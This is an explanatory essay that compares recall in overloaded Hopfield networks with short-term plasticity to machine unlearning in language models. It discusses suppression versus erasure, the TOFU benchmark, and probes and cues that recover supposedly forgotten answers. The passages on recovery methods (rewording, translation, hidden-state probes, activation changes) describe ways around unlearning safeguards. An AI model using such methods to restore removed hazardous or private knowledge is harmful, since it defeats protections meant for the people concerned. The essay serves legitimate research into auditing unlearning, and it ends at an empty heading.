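# Can temporary activation states bring back knowledge that a language model was trained to forget? The comparison with Hopfield networks

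## How Hopfield networks and language models store and lose knowledge

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for making a trained AI model forget part of what it learned, such as a private person's details, a copyrighted book or instructions for making a weapon. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from so much text that retraining one without the unwanted material usually costs too much. Developers instead adjust the finished model so that it stops giving the answers it used to give. It is much harder to determine whether the model has lost the knowledge or still stores it but fails to produce it.

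The Hopfield network, a mathematical model of memory that is older and far simpler than a language model, loses its ability to recall when it stores too many patterns. Del Gaudio, Ghimenti and Ganguli (2025), in *Short-term plasticity recalls forgotten memories through a trampoline mechanism*, showed that rapid, temporary changes in the connections can restore recall without altering the permanent connections. Similarly, a temporary change in a language model's internal activity might bring back what unlearning seemed to remove, without retraining, but this is only a hypothesis. If an answer reappears after an intervention, it may have been in the model all along, the intervention may have supplied it, or the model may have learned it again.

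### The Hopfield network

Given an incomplete or slightly wrong pattern, a Hopfield network finds the most similar one it has stored. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the physics Nobel Prize that John Hopfield shared that year, compared this to trying to remember the rare word for the sloping floor of a cinema. You might think of "ramp", then perhaps "radial", before reaching "rake". *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) uses the example of a journal reference. A good memory of this kind should return the whole reference from one author's name and the year, even if the name is misspelled.

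The network has N simple units, or neurons, each in one of two states. Hopfield used 1 and 0; most later work uses +1 and −1, which makes the algebra cleaner. A pattern is a list of N such values, like a black-and-white picture with N pixels. To store P patterns, one sets the connection between neurons i and j to

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

where ξ_i^μ is the value of neuron i in pattern μ and the sum runs over all P patterns. A pattern adds 1/N to the connection if its two neurons agree and subtracts 1/N if they differ. This is a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons active together become more strongly connected. No single connection holds a pattern. Each pattern lies spread over all the connections, and each connection carries a little of every pattern.

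For recall, one sets the neurons to the cue and lets them run. One at a time, in random order, each neuron adds up its inputs, h_i = Σ_j J_ij S_j, where S_j is the present state of neuron j, and takes the value +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The connections do not change while this goes on. Hopfield showed that, with symmetric connections, such updates never raise a quantity that physicists call the energy:

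E = −½ Σ J_ij S_i S_j (over all pairs with i ≠ j)

The network has a finite number of states, so its energy cannot fall forever, and the activity settles in a state where no single flip would lower the energy further. That state is an attractor if nearby states flow into it, and the states that do so make up its basin of attraction. Torres and Kappen (2013), in *Emerging phenomena in neural networks with dynamic synapses and their computational implications*, describe how activity that starts inside a memory's basin moves towards that memory. In a network that works well, the attractors are the stored patterns or states very close to them.

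The usual measure of success is the overlap, m = (1/N) Σ_i S_i ξ_i. It equals 1 when the activity matches the pattern exactly and is near 0 when the two are unrelated. An overlap of 0.9 means 5 percent of the neurons are wrong.

Recall depends on the cue even in an intact network. Hopfield stored 5 patterns in 30 neurons and started the network from damaged copies of them. With up to 5 neurons wrong, it reached the nearest memory more than 90 percent of the time. With 12 wrong, the rate fell to about 20 percent, twice the rate expected by chance.

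### What happens when the network is too full

Suppose the activity matches pattern 1 exactly. Putting the formula for J_ij into the formula for the input gives, to a good approximation,

h_i = ξ_i^1 + (1/N) Σ_μ Σ_j ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ ξ_j^1 (over the other patterns, μ ≠ 1)

The term ξ_i^1 is the correct value, with strength 1, and it keeps the neuron in its current state. The remaining terms are noise from the other patterns. For random patterns, this noise is a sum of roughly PN values of +1 or −1, divided by N, so it averages zero and has a typical size of √(P/N). The ratio P/N is the load, written α. At a load of 0.01, the noise is about 0.1 against a signal of 1, and practically no neuron flips. At a load of 0.138, the noise is about 0.37, and about 4 neurons in 1,000 receive an input with the wrong sign.

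Four in a thousand sounds harmless. But each wrong neuron sends wrong input to all the others, which weakens the signal and can tip more of them over. Whether this dies out or runs away is what Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, worked out for very large networks. At zero temperature, meaning no randomness in the updates, their condition for a stable memory is

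m = erf(m / √(2αr))

Here √(αr) is the size of the noise, including the effect of feedback, and erf, the error function, converts a signal-to-noise ratio into a share of correct neurons. The overlap m must have the same value on both sides of the equation. Solutions other than m = 0 exist only up to a load of about 0.138, the critical capacity, so a network of 1,000 neurons can hold about 138 random patterns.

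At the critical load, the overlap is still 0.967, with about 1.5 percent of the neurons wrong, but just above it the retrieval solution suddenly disappears. Amit and colleagues used a simplifying assumption (replica symmetry) and expected the exact threshold to be slightly higher. Hopfield's simulations had already pointed to a limit of about 0.15N. With 100 neurons and 5 patterns, nearly every memory was stable, while with 15 patterns, about half ended with fewer than 5 errors and the rest drifted to quite different states. If no errors are allowed, the capacity is much lower, at N/(2 ln N), or about 72 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Adding patterns beyond the limit makes all the memories irretrievable, unless the network has some way to drop old ones.

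Below a load of about 0.05, the stored patterns are the deepest valleys in the energy landscape. Between 0.05 and 0.138, the stored patterns are still valleys, but other valleys that resemble no stored pattern are deeper. Physicists call these other states spin-glass states, after a kind of disordered magnet, and the network's activity ends up in them above the critical capacity.

The connections still contain a trace of every stored pattern when recall fails, because the sum that defines J_ij includes a term for each one. A stored pattern has an energy of about −N/2 at any fixed load, above or below capacity, while a random pattern that was never stored has an energy near 0. Anyone who has the connections and a candidate pattern can therefore tell whether it was stored, even if the network moves away from that pattern when started there. The simulations in *Statistical mechanics of neural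 networks near saturation* (1987) fit this picture. Above the critical load, the final overlaps were not zero, but there were too many errors for meaningful retrieval.

The Hopfield network is appealing as a model of forgetting because we know exactly what it stored, can show that the trace is still there, and can observe recall failing anyway. All three are harder to do with a language model.

### How a language model computes an answer

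A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights, often billions of numbers, hold what it learned in training. They stay fixed while it answers, but its activations, the temporary values it computes from the text, change as the text grows.

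The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA-2-7B, a widely studied model, has 32 layers. Each layer revises the vector at each position, and the vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes this computation as a sequence of steps. The text so far, C, produces a final hidden state R = f(C; θ), where θ stands for the weights of all the layers. An output matrix W and an offset b turn R into one score per token in the vocabulary, V = WR + b. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, giving token i a probability of exp(V_i) divided by the sum of exp(V_j) over the whole vocabulary.

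Each layer has one part that processes each position separately and another, called attention, that brings in information from earlier positions. For every earlier token, the layer stores two vectors, a key and a value. It then computes a third vector, a query, from the current position, compares it with all the keys, and takes a weighted average of the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. The keys and values last only while the text is in use, so they serve as a temporary memory in addition to the permanent one in the weights.

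A language model's trained weights correspond loosely to J_ij, and its hidden states to the neurons' activity. A Hopfield network updates its neurons repeatedly until it settles, which the falling energy guarantees. A language model sends each token through its layers once, and no known energy function has to fall as it does so. Nothing in its design makes a hidden state return to a "memory" after a push, so we shouldn't assume that facts in a language model are attractors. The energy test above was easy because the Hopfield network's weights are a sum with one term per memory, but nobody can write a language model's weights as a sum with one term per fact. The two systems also lose knowledge for different reasons. Storing too many memories in a Hopfield network ruins recall indiscriminately, while in unlearning a developer trains the model against chosen answers and tries to leave the rest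 unchanged.

### Unlearning and its yardstick

An unlearning task divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) distinguishes three models. The full model is trained on both sets, and the retain model is trained only on the retain set. The unlearned model is a full model that has been changed by an unlearning method, and it should be indistinguishable from the retain model.

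Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this aim. Their definition compares distributions of models because training involves chance, so two retain models with different random seeds will not be identical. Unlearning approximately succeeds if the distance between the distribution of unlearned models and the distribution of retain models is at most some tolerance τ. One can measure the distance in the weights or in behaviour, but the reference is always a model that never saw the forget set.

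Four kinds of method come up again and again.

- Gradient ascent is training in reverse: it changes the weights so that the correct answers in the forget set become less likely. Nothing bounds the process, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that used alone it soon drives the model's general usefulness to zero and leaves it producing gibberish.
- Negative preference optimization, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy, minimizes (2/β) log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and the original model give to the forget-set answer and β is a positive constant. Once π has fallen far below π_ref the push fades, so the collapse comes much more slowly.
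- Training towards "I don't know" is ordinary training on the forget-set questions with a refusal in place of the true answer.
- Methods that distort hidden states, of which representation misdirection (RMU) is the best known, push the activity that forget-set text produces at chosen layers towards random targets, so that later layers have little sensible to work with.

Developers often combine the forgetting part with ordinary training on the retain set, to limit the damage to everything else.

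Researchers disagree on how to classify these methods. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify them by intention, with gradient ascent and negative preference optimization among methods meant to remove knowledge, and refusal training and hidden-state distortion among methods meant to suppress it. Yoon and colleagues also classify methods by their main aim, but they count gradient ascent and negative preference optimization as suppression, because both work mostly by lowering the probability of certain outputs and do not in general guarantee a match with the retain model. Yoon and colleagues' classification seems the safer starting point, and Ren and colleagues themselves report growing evidence that methods intended for removal may only suppress knowledge in practice.

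### The TOFU benchmark

With ordinary training data, it is hard to say what a model should no longer know, because a fact about a real person may occur in thousands of documents, some of them outside the forget set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by inventing people. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, covering details such as birthplace, genre, prizes and parents' occupations. One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. Because these people do not exist, a model can have learned about them only from these 4,000 questions and answers.

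The researchers train an existing model a little further (fine-tune it) on all 200 authors, then use an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The retain model takes little compute to make here, since it needs only the same fine-tuning without those authors. This is much of the benchmark's value. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

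Later experiments rely on its scoring. One score, ROUGE, measures how many of the true answer's words the model reproduces in order. LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.98 on questions about the authors after fine-tuning, but it had already scored 0.36 before seeing any of them, by guessing and echoing the question. A model that knows nothing about the authors can therefore score well above zero. The main test uses the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true one. Maini and colleagues compute this ratio for every forget-set question in both the unlearned and the retain model, then apply a statistical test to the two sets of ratios. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test cannot tell the models apart at the usual threshold.

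None of the four methods tested passed with only 2 authors to forget. With more authors, some methods reached high scores, but the resulting models were useless for other purposes. One answered a question about an author's future plans with "running running running". Negative preference optimization later did much better. Even a perfect score would leave open whether the model still stores the knowledge, because the test measures only output probabilities.

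### Three things "forgotten" can mean

In its weakest sense, "forgotten" means that the model does not produce the answer. This is easy to test by asking ordinary questions and scoring the replies, but the results are weak evidence about anything else. A model that refuses every question about an author passes this test. It may still fail a comparison with the retain model because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, a model that never saw the data would still get some answers partly right. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this level behavioural suppression and makes it the first in its graded scheme. Behavioural suppression protects against someone who can only send ordinary prompts.

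A stronger claim is that a given cue does not reach the knowledge. The cue might be a rewording, a translation, a hint placed earlier in the conversation, or a direct change to the hidden states. Such a claim applies only to the cue tested, just as Hopfield's 30-neuron network recalled a memory from a copy with 5 errors but mostly failed from one with 12. Yoon and colleagues note that rewording a question or asking it in another language often brings back supposedly forgotten material. Researchers still have to test a successful cue on the retain model. If that model also gives the answer, the cue contained it or made it easy to guess, and the success is not evidence of what the unlearned model kept.

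Erasure, the strongest sense of forgetting, means that the knowledge is absent from the weights. In suppression, the knowledge remains but something blocks its expression. Failed cues cannot prove erasure, however many are tried, because the next one may work. Maini and colleagues cite a result by Thudi and others that in certain scenarios unlearning cannot be audited, even with a record of the whole training run.

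Outputs are a poor guide to the weights partly because of geometry, as Reisizadeh and colleagues explain. Suppose v is a direction in the space of hidden states for which Wv has the same value for every token. Moving the hidden state along v shifts all the scores equally, the softmax cancels the shift, and the probabilities stay the same. A hidden state could therefore carry the full answer along v without affecting the output. Their theorem shows that the output contains at most ε² Var(μ_S) of information about the secret, where ε measures how far Wv departs from that equal shift and μ_S is the part of the signal along v that varies with the secret. The information in the hidden state has a lower bound that does not involve ε. The two bounds are not quite comparable because only the output bound holds the prompt fixed, so I would not rely on the theorem for more than the geometric point.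 It shows that complete suppression without erasure is possible, but leaves open whether real methods do this.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate output matrix, called a probe, on the hidden states of each layer of unlearned models. They trained the probes on part of the forget set and tested them on the rest. One question, from a benchmark of news articles, asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with negative preference optimization answered 2004, while the probe at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005. Across three benchmarks, the probes recovered a substantial amount of the supposedly forgotten material.

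If a hidden state contains an answer that is not in the prompt, the answer must have come from the weights, so results like these are evidence about what the model stores as well as what it outputs. But the probe was trained on some of the forget-set answers, and it may have learned something from them that helps it predict the others. The right baseline is therefore a retain model put through the same procedure.

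*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods in image classifiers by adjusting selected internal features while the classifiers ran. With most methods, this largely restored the unlearned categories. It also restored them in classifiers retrained from a pretrained starting point, because the general visual features from pretraining were enough to rebuild them. Recovery is therefore evidence of a surviving trace only to the extent that it exceeds what the same intervention achieves in a model that never trained on the forget set.

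## An overloaded Hopfield network that recalls through temporary synaptic changes

Suppose a Hopfield network has a load of 0.2, well above the critical capacity of about 0.138. With 1,000 neurons it stores 200 random patterns, and none of them is stable. Start it from a damaged copy of one pattern with an overlap of 0.46, so that 27 percent of the neurons have the wrong value. The target pattern gives each neuron a signal of 0.46 in the correct direction. The other 199 patterns add noise with a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. The noise overturns the signal in about 15 percent of the neurons, so if all of them update at once, only 15 percent are wrong afterwards. The overlap has risen to

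m′ = erf(0.46 / √(2 × 0.2)) ≈ 0.70

This arithmetic is only an illustration, because it uses two-valued neurons that all update together, whereas Del Gaudio and colleagues analyse neurons with graded outputs in continuous time. But it shows that a network can move towards a memory it cannot keep, and their result depends on this effect.

The formula is reliable only for the first step, because it assumes that the noise is independent of the current activity. Reusing it from 0.70 would wrongly predict excellent recall, with the overlap rising to 0.88, then 0.95, and settling at about 0.97. The assumption holds at first because we damaged the pattern without regard to the other 199. Afterwards, each neuron's value depends partly on the noise it has just received, so the activity starts to overlap slightly with many of the other patterns. These small overlaps feed back through the connections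 and increase the noise until it pulls the activity away from the target.

The first step improves recall only if the load α is low enough. For small m, the formula gives roughly m√(2/(πα)), which is larger than m when α is below 2/π, or about 0.64. Gardner and others derived this limit decades ago, as Clark (2025) recounts in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*. The first step therefore still increases m at four times the critical capacity.

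### Transient retrieval

Physicists call this rise and fall transient retrieval, in which the activity moves towards a stored pattern for a while and then leaves it. Researchers noticed it in the 1980s and 1990s but mostly did not pursue it, partly because they could not solve the equations for the whole course of the activity. Clark solved them numerically for graded neurons, using dynamical mean-field theory. The theory replaces a very large network with one typical neuron that receives random input, and requires the input's statistics to match the activity such neurons would produce. Simulations with 20,000 neurons agreed closely with the solutions.

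In Clark's version of the Hopfield network, the critical load was about 0.13. Above it, no starting point led to stable recall. But the overlap rose quickly and fell slowly, so for some time the network looked much like one that was recalling properly. The same thing happened below the critical load when the activity started outside the memory's basin of attraction.

The energy explains the difference in speed. Below capacity, a stored pattern lies near an energy minimum. Overloading removes the minimum but leaves the energy almost flat near the pattern. Clark found that the energy dropped steeply while the overlap was rising, then very gradually while the activity drifted across the flat region and away from the pattern. So the stored pattern still affects the motion even though it is no longer an attractor.

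Clark also plotted the highest overlap the network reached against its starting overlap. These curves changed smoothly as the load passed the critical value. The sudden collapse that Amit and colleagues calculated concerns the network's final state, so it is little guide to the states the network passes through earlier. It is also slightly uncertain whether the overlap eventually falls to zero. Clark's late overlaps seemed to stay above zero, but the calculation could not run long enough to settle the matter, while Del Gaudio and colleagues describe a decay to zero in very large networks.

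Transient retrieval is awkward to use because someone has to read the network's activity at the right moment. In an overloaded network, that moment comes immediately with a perfect cue and latest with a cue of intermediate quality. The overlap between the activity and the stored pattern peaks at that moment, but only someone who already knows the pattern, and so doesn't need to retrieve it, can measure the overlap.

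### A second, temporary set of connections

Del Gaudio and colleagues give the network a way to stay near the pattern. They describe neuron i by a membrane potential x_i, which changes according to

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j W_ij φ(x_j), with φ(x) = tanh(γx)

The first term makes the potential decay, and the decay time is the unit of time. The function φ turns the potential into an output between −1 and +1. The gain γ sets how steep φ is, and at a very high gain the neurons behave almost like the two-valued ones in the example above.

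The connections have two parts:

W_ij(t) = J_ij + A_ij(t)

J is the ordinary Hopfield matrix with its P stored patterns, and it never changes. A is the temporary part. It starts at zero and follows the rule

p dA_ij/dt = −A_ij + (k/N) φ_i φ_j

The term −A_ij makes old changes fade. The other term makes the connection between two neurons more positive if their outputs have the same sign and more negative if the signs differ. The plasticity timescale p sets how quickly A builds up and fades, and k sets its strength. This is short-term plasticity, and it is associative because the change depends on the neurons at both ends of the connection.

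If the activity stays in one state, A approaches (k/N) φ_i φ_j, which has the same form as the (1/N) ξ_i ξ_j that a stored pattern contributes to J. In effect, the network temporarily stores its current activity as an extra pattern, which at k = 1 is about as strong as the others. The rule for A does not include the stored patterns, so it contains no information about which state is the right one.

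The change lasts only while activity sustains it. If the neurons stop firing, A shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/p). With p = 2, less than 1 percent of it remains after 10 units of time, and the network is back to J alone and as overloaded as before.

### The trampoline

A fixed Hopfield network always moves downhill in energy. With plasticity, the neurons and the connections move downhill together in a joint energy:

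L = −½ Σ_ij W_ij φ_i φ_j + Σ_i ∫₀^φ_i φ⁻¹(v) dv + (N/4k) Σ_ij A_ij²

The first term is Hopfield's energy with the temporary connections included. The second is the cost of driving neurons to strong outputs, and the third is the cost of large temporary connections. Differentiating L and putting in the two equations of motion gives

dL/dt = −Σ_i (dφ_i/dt)(dx_i/dt) − (N/2kp) Σ_ij (A_ij − (k/N) φ_i φ_j)²

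A neuron's output always moves in the same direction as its potential, so the products in the first sum cannot be negative. The squares in the second sum cannot be negative either. L therefore falls until the neurons have stopped changing and A has finished adjusting to them.

For the neurons alone, however, the energy landscape keeps changing. When the activity has spent some time near a state ψ, A is close to (k/N) ψ_i ψ_j and adds −(k/2N)(Σ_i ψ_i φ_i)² to the energy. This term is lowest for states that resemble ψ. Del Gaudio and colleagues compare this to a heavy ball on a trampoline. The surface sinks under the ball, so a ball that would roll off a rigid slope slows down and can come to rest in its own dip. In the overloaded network, the landscape is almost flat near a stored pattern, so the activity stays there long enough for a dip to form.

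### What a static analysis finds

The usual way to study a Hopfield network is to ignore the motion and ask where it can stop. At a resting point, A equals (k/N) φ_i φ_j exactly, and the total input that neuron i receives through its temporary connections is

Σ_j A_ij φ_j = k q φ_i

where q is the average squared output, (1/N) Σ_j φ_j². All N temporary connections into the neuron reduce to a single effect: the neuron reinforces its own output with strength kq. A fixed network with larger numbers on the diagonal of J would have the same resting points.

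Del Gaudio and colleagues used this to calculate the boundary between remembering and forgetting, and in this analysis plasticity helped very little. Plasticity of strength 0.4 enlarged the region of successful recall somewhat at moderate gains and hardly at all at high ones. The highest capacity, which the network approaches as the gain becomes infinite, stayed at 0.138. They argue that a neuron with infinite gain responds only to the sign of its input, so extra input in the direction it already points makes no difference. Plasticity also reduced the range of conditions in which each memory has a single resting point.

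The analysis fails because self-reinforcement makes a neuron's output depend on its past. Let h be the input that neuron i receives from the rest of the network and Γ the total strength of the feedback from its own output. At rest, its output satisfies φ_i = tanh(γ(h + Γφ_i)). If Γ is large enough, this equation has two stable solutions for the same h, one positive and one negative. The neuron keeps the sign it already had, so its present input alone no longer determines its output. Many resting points then exist near a memory, and only the path of the network's activity determines which one it reaches.

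Hara and Kabashima (2026), in *DMFT analysis of Hopfield network with plasticity*, measured this feedback in a closely related network that moves in discrete time steps. At a load of 0.1 and a starting overlap of 0.8, the feedback from interference among the stored patterns had a strength of about 0.07, while the feedback from the temporary connections had a strength of about 2.95. A formula that included only the interference feedback predicted the neurons' final outputs with a root-mean-square error of about 0.31. Including both kinds of feedback reduced the error to about 0.005. Hara and Kabashima conclude that plasticity improves recall by locking each neuron onto the branch it has already taken. This helps only if the stored patterns have first steered the activity onto the right branches.

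A simpler reason to distrust the static analysis is that it cannot capture how recall depends on the timescale p. Recall depends strongly on p in the full dynamics, but p appears in neither the equations for the resting points nor the energy L.

### What happens when the network runs

Del Gaudio and colleagues then tracked the network's activity over time using dynamical mean-field theory and simulations of 20,000 neurons. They set the load above 0.138 and started the network at an overlap of about 0.46 with the target.

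Without plasticity, the overlap rose to 0.82 at around t = 1.5 and then slowly decayed towards zero. Weak plasticity raised the peak and slowed the decay, but the network still lost the memory. Once k exceeded about 0.8, the overlap levelled off above zero, a state called plastic retrieval.

A very slow decay can look like a plateau, so they also tested whether the final state was stable. They calculated how small disturbances to the neurons and connections would develop around a state that the network had reached with k = 1. All of the disturbances died out, so the combined system does have a resting point near the memory, although J alone no longer has one.

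The final overlap first rises and then falls as the plasticity strength k increases. At large k it can end up below 0.82, the overlap that the network briefly reaches without plasticity. The temporary connections start recording at once, while the activity is still a poor copy of the target. If they are too strong, they hold the network to this early version before J has had time to correct it.

Hara and Kabashima mapped this trade-off in more detail. They started their network at an overlap of 0.5 and looked for the highest load at which the overlap was at least 0.95 after 100 steps. This maximum load rose as they increased the plasticity strength to about 8, then fell at higher strengths. At an extreme strength of 150, the final overlap was close to the starting overlap at every load, so the stored patterns had almost no influence on the result.

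Their strength of 8 isn't directly comparable with the threshold of 0.8, because their temporary connections respond ten times more slowly than their neurons, and 100 steps is only about as long as such a connection takes to build up. The two networks also differ in gain and in the strength of their permanent connections. The curve has the same shape in both networks, with too little plasticity failing to hold the memory and too much holding the cue instead.

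At a load of 0.2 and a gain of 3.4, Del Gaudio and colleagues found the best recall at p ≈ 2, with only a weak dependence on k. This is close to the time at which the overlap peaks without plasticity. The dip forms too late if p is much larger, while a much smaller p makes A follow the activity so closely that the dip moves with the activity and no longer holds it back. If a connection's two neurons kept constant outputs for 1.5 units of time, the connection would reach 53 percent of its full temporary change with p = 2, but only 7 percent with p = 20.

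All of this requires a fairly good cue. If a pattern's initial overlap with the activity is at chance level, about 1/√N, it stays there over the times that Clark considers. Plasticity can therefore stabilize a forgotten memory only if the activity is already approaching it.

### Recall that exceeds the cue

Overloading destroys stable recall but leaves every stored pattern in J. The clearest sign of this in the running network is the rise from 0.46 to 0.82 with k = 0, because everything the network adds to the cue in that run comes from J. Plasticity stops the activity from leaving the pattern again.

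The stability of the final state would not by itself have been evidence of this. In 1992, Dong and Hopfield studied a network with only temporary connections, and the equations of Del Gaudio and colleagues reduce to theirs when J = 0. Such a network stores no patterns. Its resting points satisfy x_i = k q φ_i, and with k = 1 and a gain of 3.4, this has a solution with outputs of about ±0.998 for any choice of signs. If you chose the signs at random and drove the network into that state, it would stay there. Del Gaudio and colleagues also cite work by Clark and Abbott showing that the same kind of plasticity can freeze chaotic activity into a fixed state when the permanent connections are random and store no patterns.

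What a network with J = 0 cannot do is correct its cue. If one solves the rule for A, the temporary input to neuron i at time t comes out as

(k/p) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)/p) C(t,s) φ_i(s) ds

where C(t,s) is the average over all neurons of the output at time t multiplied by the output at time s. The only neuron whose past appears in this expression, apart from that average, is neuron i itself. If it starts out positive, its input is positive too, so its potential may shrink but never crosses zero. The same argument holds for every neuron and keeps C positive. If 27 percent of the neurons have the wrong sign at the start, the same 27 percent have the wrong sign at the end.

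The test of recall is whether the final state matches the target more closely than the cue did. Stability alone does not show this, because plasticity that merely preserves the cue also keeps its errors. If wrong neurons become right more often than right ones become wrong, the corrections must have come from the permanent connections. Hara and Kabashima's network with a strength of 150 fails this test. It holds a steady state, but that state has a high overlap with the target only if the cue had one.

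With graded neurons, the overlap m can rise just because the outputs become stronger, even if no neuron changes sign. Clark therefore divides the overlap by the overall size of the activity, and Hara and Kabashima count only signs. Both still find that networks with stored patterns can end up closer to a stored pattern than the cue was.

Failure on this test, like the failure of any cue, does not show that the trace is missing. With a plasticity strength of 150, J still contained all the patterns, but the network failed to use them because the temporary connections outweighed the permanent ones.

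For a language model, the cue includes everything the experimenter supplies: the prompt, any hints in it, and any information in a vector added to the hidden states. An answer that contains more than the cue still needs the comparison with a retain model, because facts about the world are connected and a language model may infer one from others. The random patterns in these Hopfield networks have no systematic relation to one another, so a large gain in overlap with one of them can hardly come from the rest.

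### Why facilitation and depression work differently

Neuroscientists have studied temporary changes in synapses for decades, but mostly a different kind that does not depend on the receiving neuron's activity. In short-term facilitation, a synapse becomes stronger for a while after the sending neuron fires, and in short-term depression it becomes weaker. Miller (2013) explains in *Stabilization of Memory States by Stochastic Facilitating Synapses* that both affect all of the sending neuron's outgoing synapses and last a few hundred milliseconds.

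Mejias, Hernandez-Gomez and Torres (2012), in *Short-term synaptic facilitation improves information retrieval in noisy neural networks*, added both effects to a Hopfield network. Their neurons have the states s = 1 (firing) and s = 0 (silent), and the connection from neuron j to neuron i has the strength J_ij D_j F_j. The depression factor D_j and the facilitation factor F_j change at each time step:

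D_j(t+1) = D_j + (1 − D_j)/τ_rec − U F_j D_j s_j

F_j(t+1) = F_j + (1 − F_j)/τ_fac + (1 − U F_j) s_j

Both factors equal 1 in a synapse at rest. Firing lowers D and raises F, then D returns to 1 over the time τ_rec and F over the time τ_fac. U is related to the share of chemical transmitter that the synapse releases when the neuron fires. With both factors fixed at 1, the model is the ordinary Hopfield network.

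Mejias and colleagues simulated 3,000 neurons at various loads and temperatures (levels of noise). They counted a memory as working if the final overlap was at least 0.75. Depression shrank the range of loads and temperatures in which memories worked, while facilitation enlarged it, often well beyond the ordinary network's range. Most of that gain was in resistance to noise.

Their formula for a network with only a few stored patterns makes this clear. An ordinary network loses its memories at a temperature of 1. With facilitation and no depression, the critical temperature is

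T_c = (1 + τ_fac) / (1 + U τ_fac)

The right-hand side is about 1.7 with U = 0.5 and τ_fac = 5, and it approaches 1/U for very long facilitation. It is also the value at which F settles in a neuron that fires constantly, so the network's tolerance of noise grows by exactly the factor by which facilitation strengthens an active synapse. Mejias and colleagues attribute this to the fast dynamics rather than stronger coupling, because their model limits synaptic strength. But the coupling is still stronger than in a synapse at rest, which seems enough to explain the result.

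Stronger synapses help against randomness from outside but much less against interference between memories. The target's signal and the noise from the other patterns arrive through the same connections, so if facilitation doubled every connection, it would double both, and without randomness no neuron would behave differently. In practice, the amount of strengthening varies between neurons, so this argument is only approximate. It agrees with Torres and Kappen, who report that in networks without randomness, facilitation can restore capacity lost to depression, but no combination of the two raises capacity above about 0.14.

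Synaptic depression weakens the active neurons' synapses, so the current memory becomes unstable and the network switches to another. Torres and Kappen show this switching in a network of 100 neurons with 10 stored patterns, and they suggest that it could help a brain move from one memory to the next. The associative plasticity in Del Gaudio and colleagues' model instead makes the current state harder to leave.

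The two kinds of plasticity also differ in how much they can record. Torres and Kappen point out that their model has one depression variable per neuron, so a firing threshold that shifts with recent activity would have the same effect. A network of 20,000 neurons has 20,000 such variables, while the associative rule gives it 400 million temporary connections, enough to hold a copy of a whole pattern of activity. Facilitation only multiplies existing connections. If J = 0, the product J_ij D_j F_j is also zero, so facilitation can't make the neurons hold one another in a state that was never stored. The associative rule adds new connections to the old ones, so it can rescue a fading memory or just as easily preserve a state that was never a memory.

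## Fast weights that undo later learning for a while

The overloaded Hopfield network keeps its permanent connections intact, whereas unlearning changes a model's weights. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) studied a case closer to unlearning, in which later training had altered the weights that held the old knowledge. They found that a temporary correction could still improve recall, even of items the correction did not involve.

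Every connection in their network has two weights. The slow weight changes gradually and holds the long-term knowledge. The fast weight changes more quickly but shrinks by 1 percent after each update, so it halves in about 69 updates if there is no further error to correct. The network computes with the sum of the two.

Hinton and Plaut compare the fast weights to a correction for a blurred photograph. You focus a camera on your computer screen and take a sharp picture, and then a colleague borrows the camera and refocuses it. When you get it back, you could refocus it, or you could photograph the same screen again, work out what turns the blurred picture into the sharp one, and apply that correction to every later picture. The old focus corresponds to the original slow weights, the colleague's refocusing to later learning, and the correction to the fast weights.

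### Rehearsing ten associations out of a hundred

The network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, and activity passed through it once, from input to output. Hinton and Plaut trained it on 100 associations, each between two random lists of ten 0s and 1s. They used backpropagation, which calculates how the error depends on each weight (the gradient) and changes the weight to reduce the error. The two weights on a connection receive the same gradient and differ only in how much it changes them and in whether they decay. After 1,300 sweeps through the list, the network had learned all 100 associations. By then the errors were so small that decay had brought the fast weights close to zero, leaving the knowledge in the slow ones.

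Hinton and Plaut then trained the network for 400 sweeps on 5 new random associations, without the old ones, until the slow weights held the new knowledge too. This damaged recall of the original 100. They next rehearsed 50 of the originals and tracked the error on both halves for 20 sweeps. Early on, the unrehearsed half improved almost as much as the rehearsed half. The effect held even when they rehearsed only 10 of the 100.

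Since the pairings were random, the 10 rehearsed answers contain no information about the other 90. But a drop in average error on those 90 doesn't by itself show that the network recovered them, because a network that had never learned them could also reduce its error, for instance by moving all its outputs towards the middle of their range. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, distinguished this kind of generalization from recovery that depends on the original learning. In networks with hidden units, they found recovery without generalization, and the amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back towards their original values. Comparing an unlearned language model with a retain model serves the same purpose as their distinction.

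The effect does not require fast weights, since Hinton and Plaut point out that their analysis applies equally well if the relearning takes place in the slow weights. With fast weights, however, the correction fades and the newer associations should return. This return is a prediction from the decay rule, because their error curves follow only the old associations. It would also be slightly imperfect, because rehearsal changes the slow weights a little too.

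### The geometry of the correction

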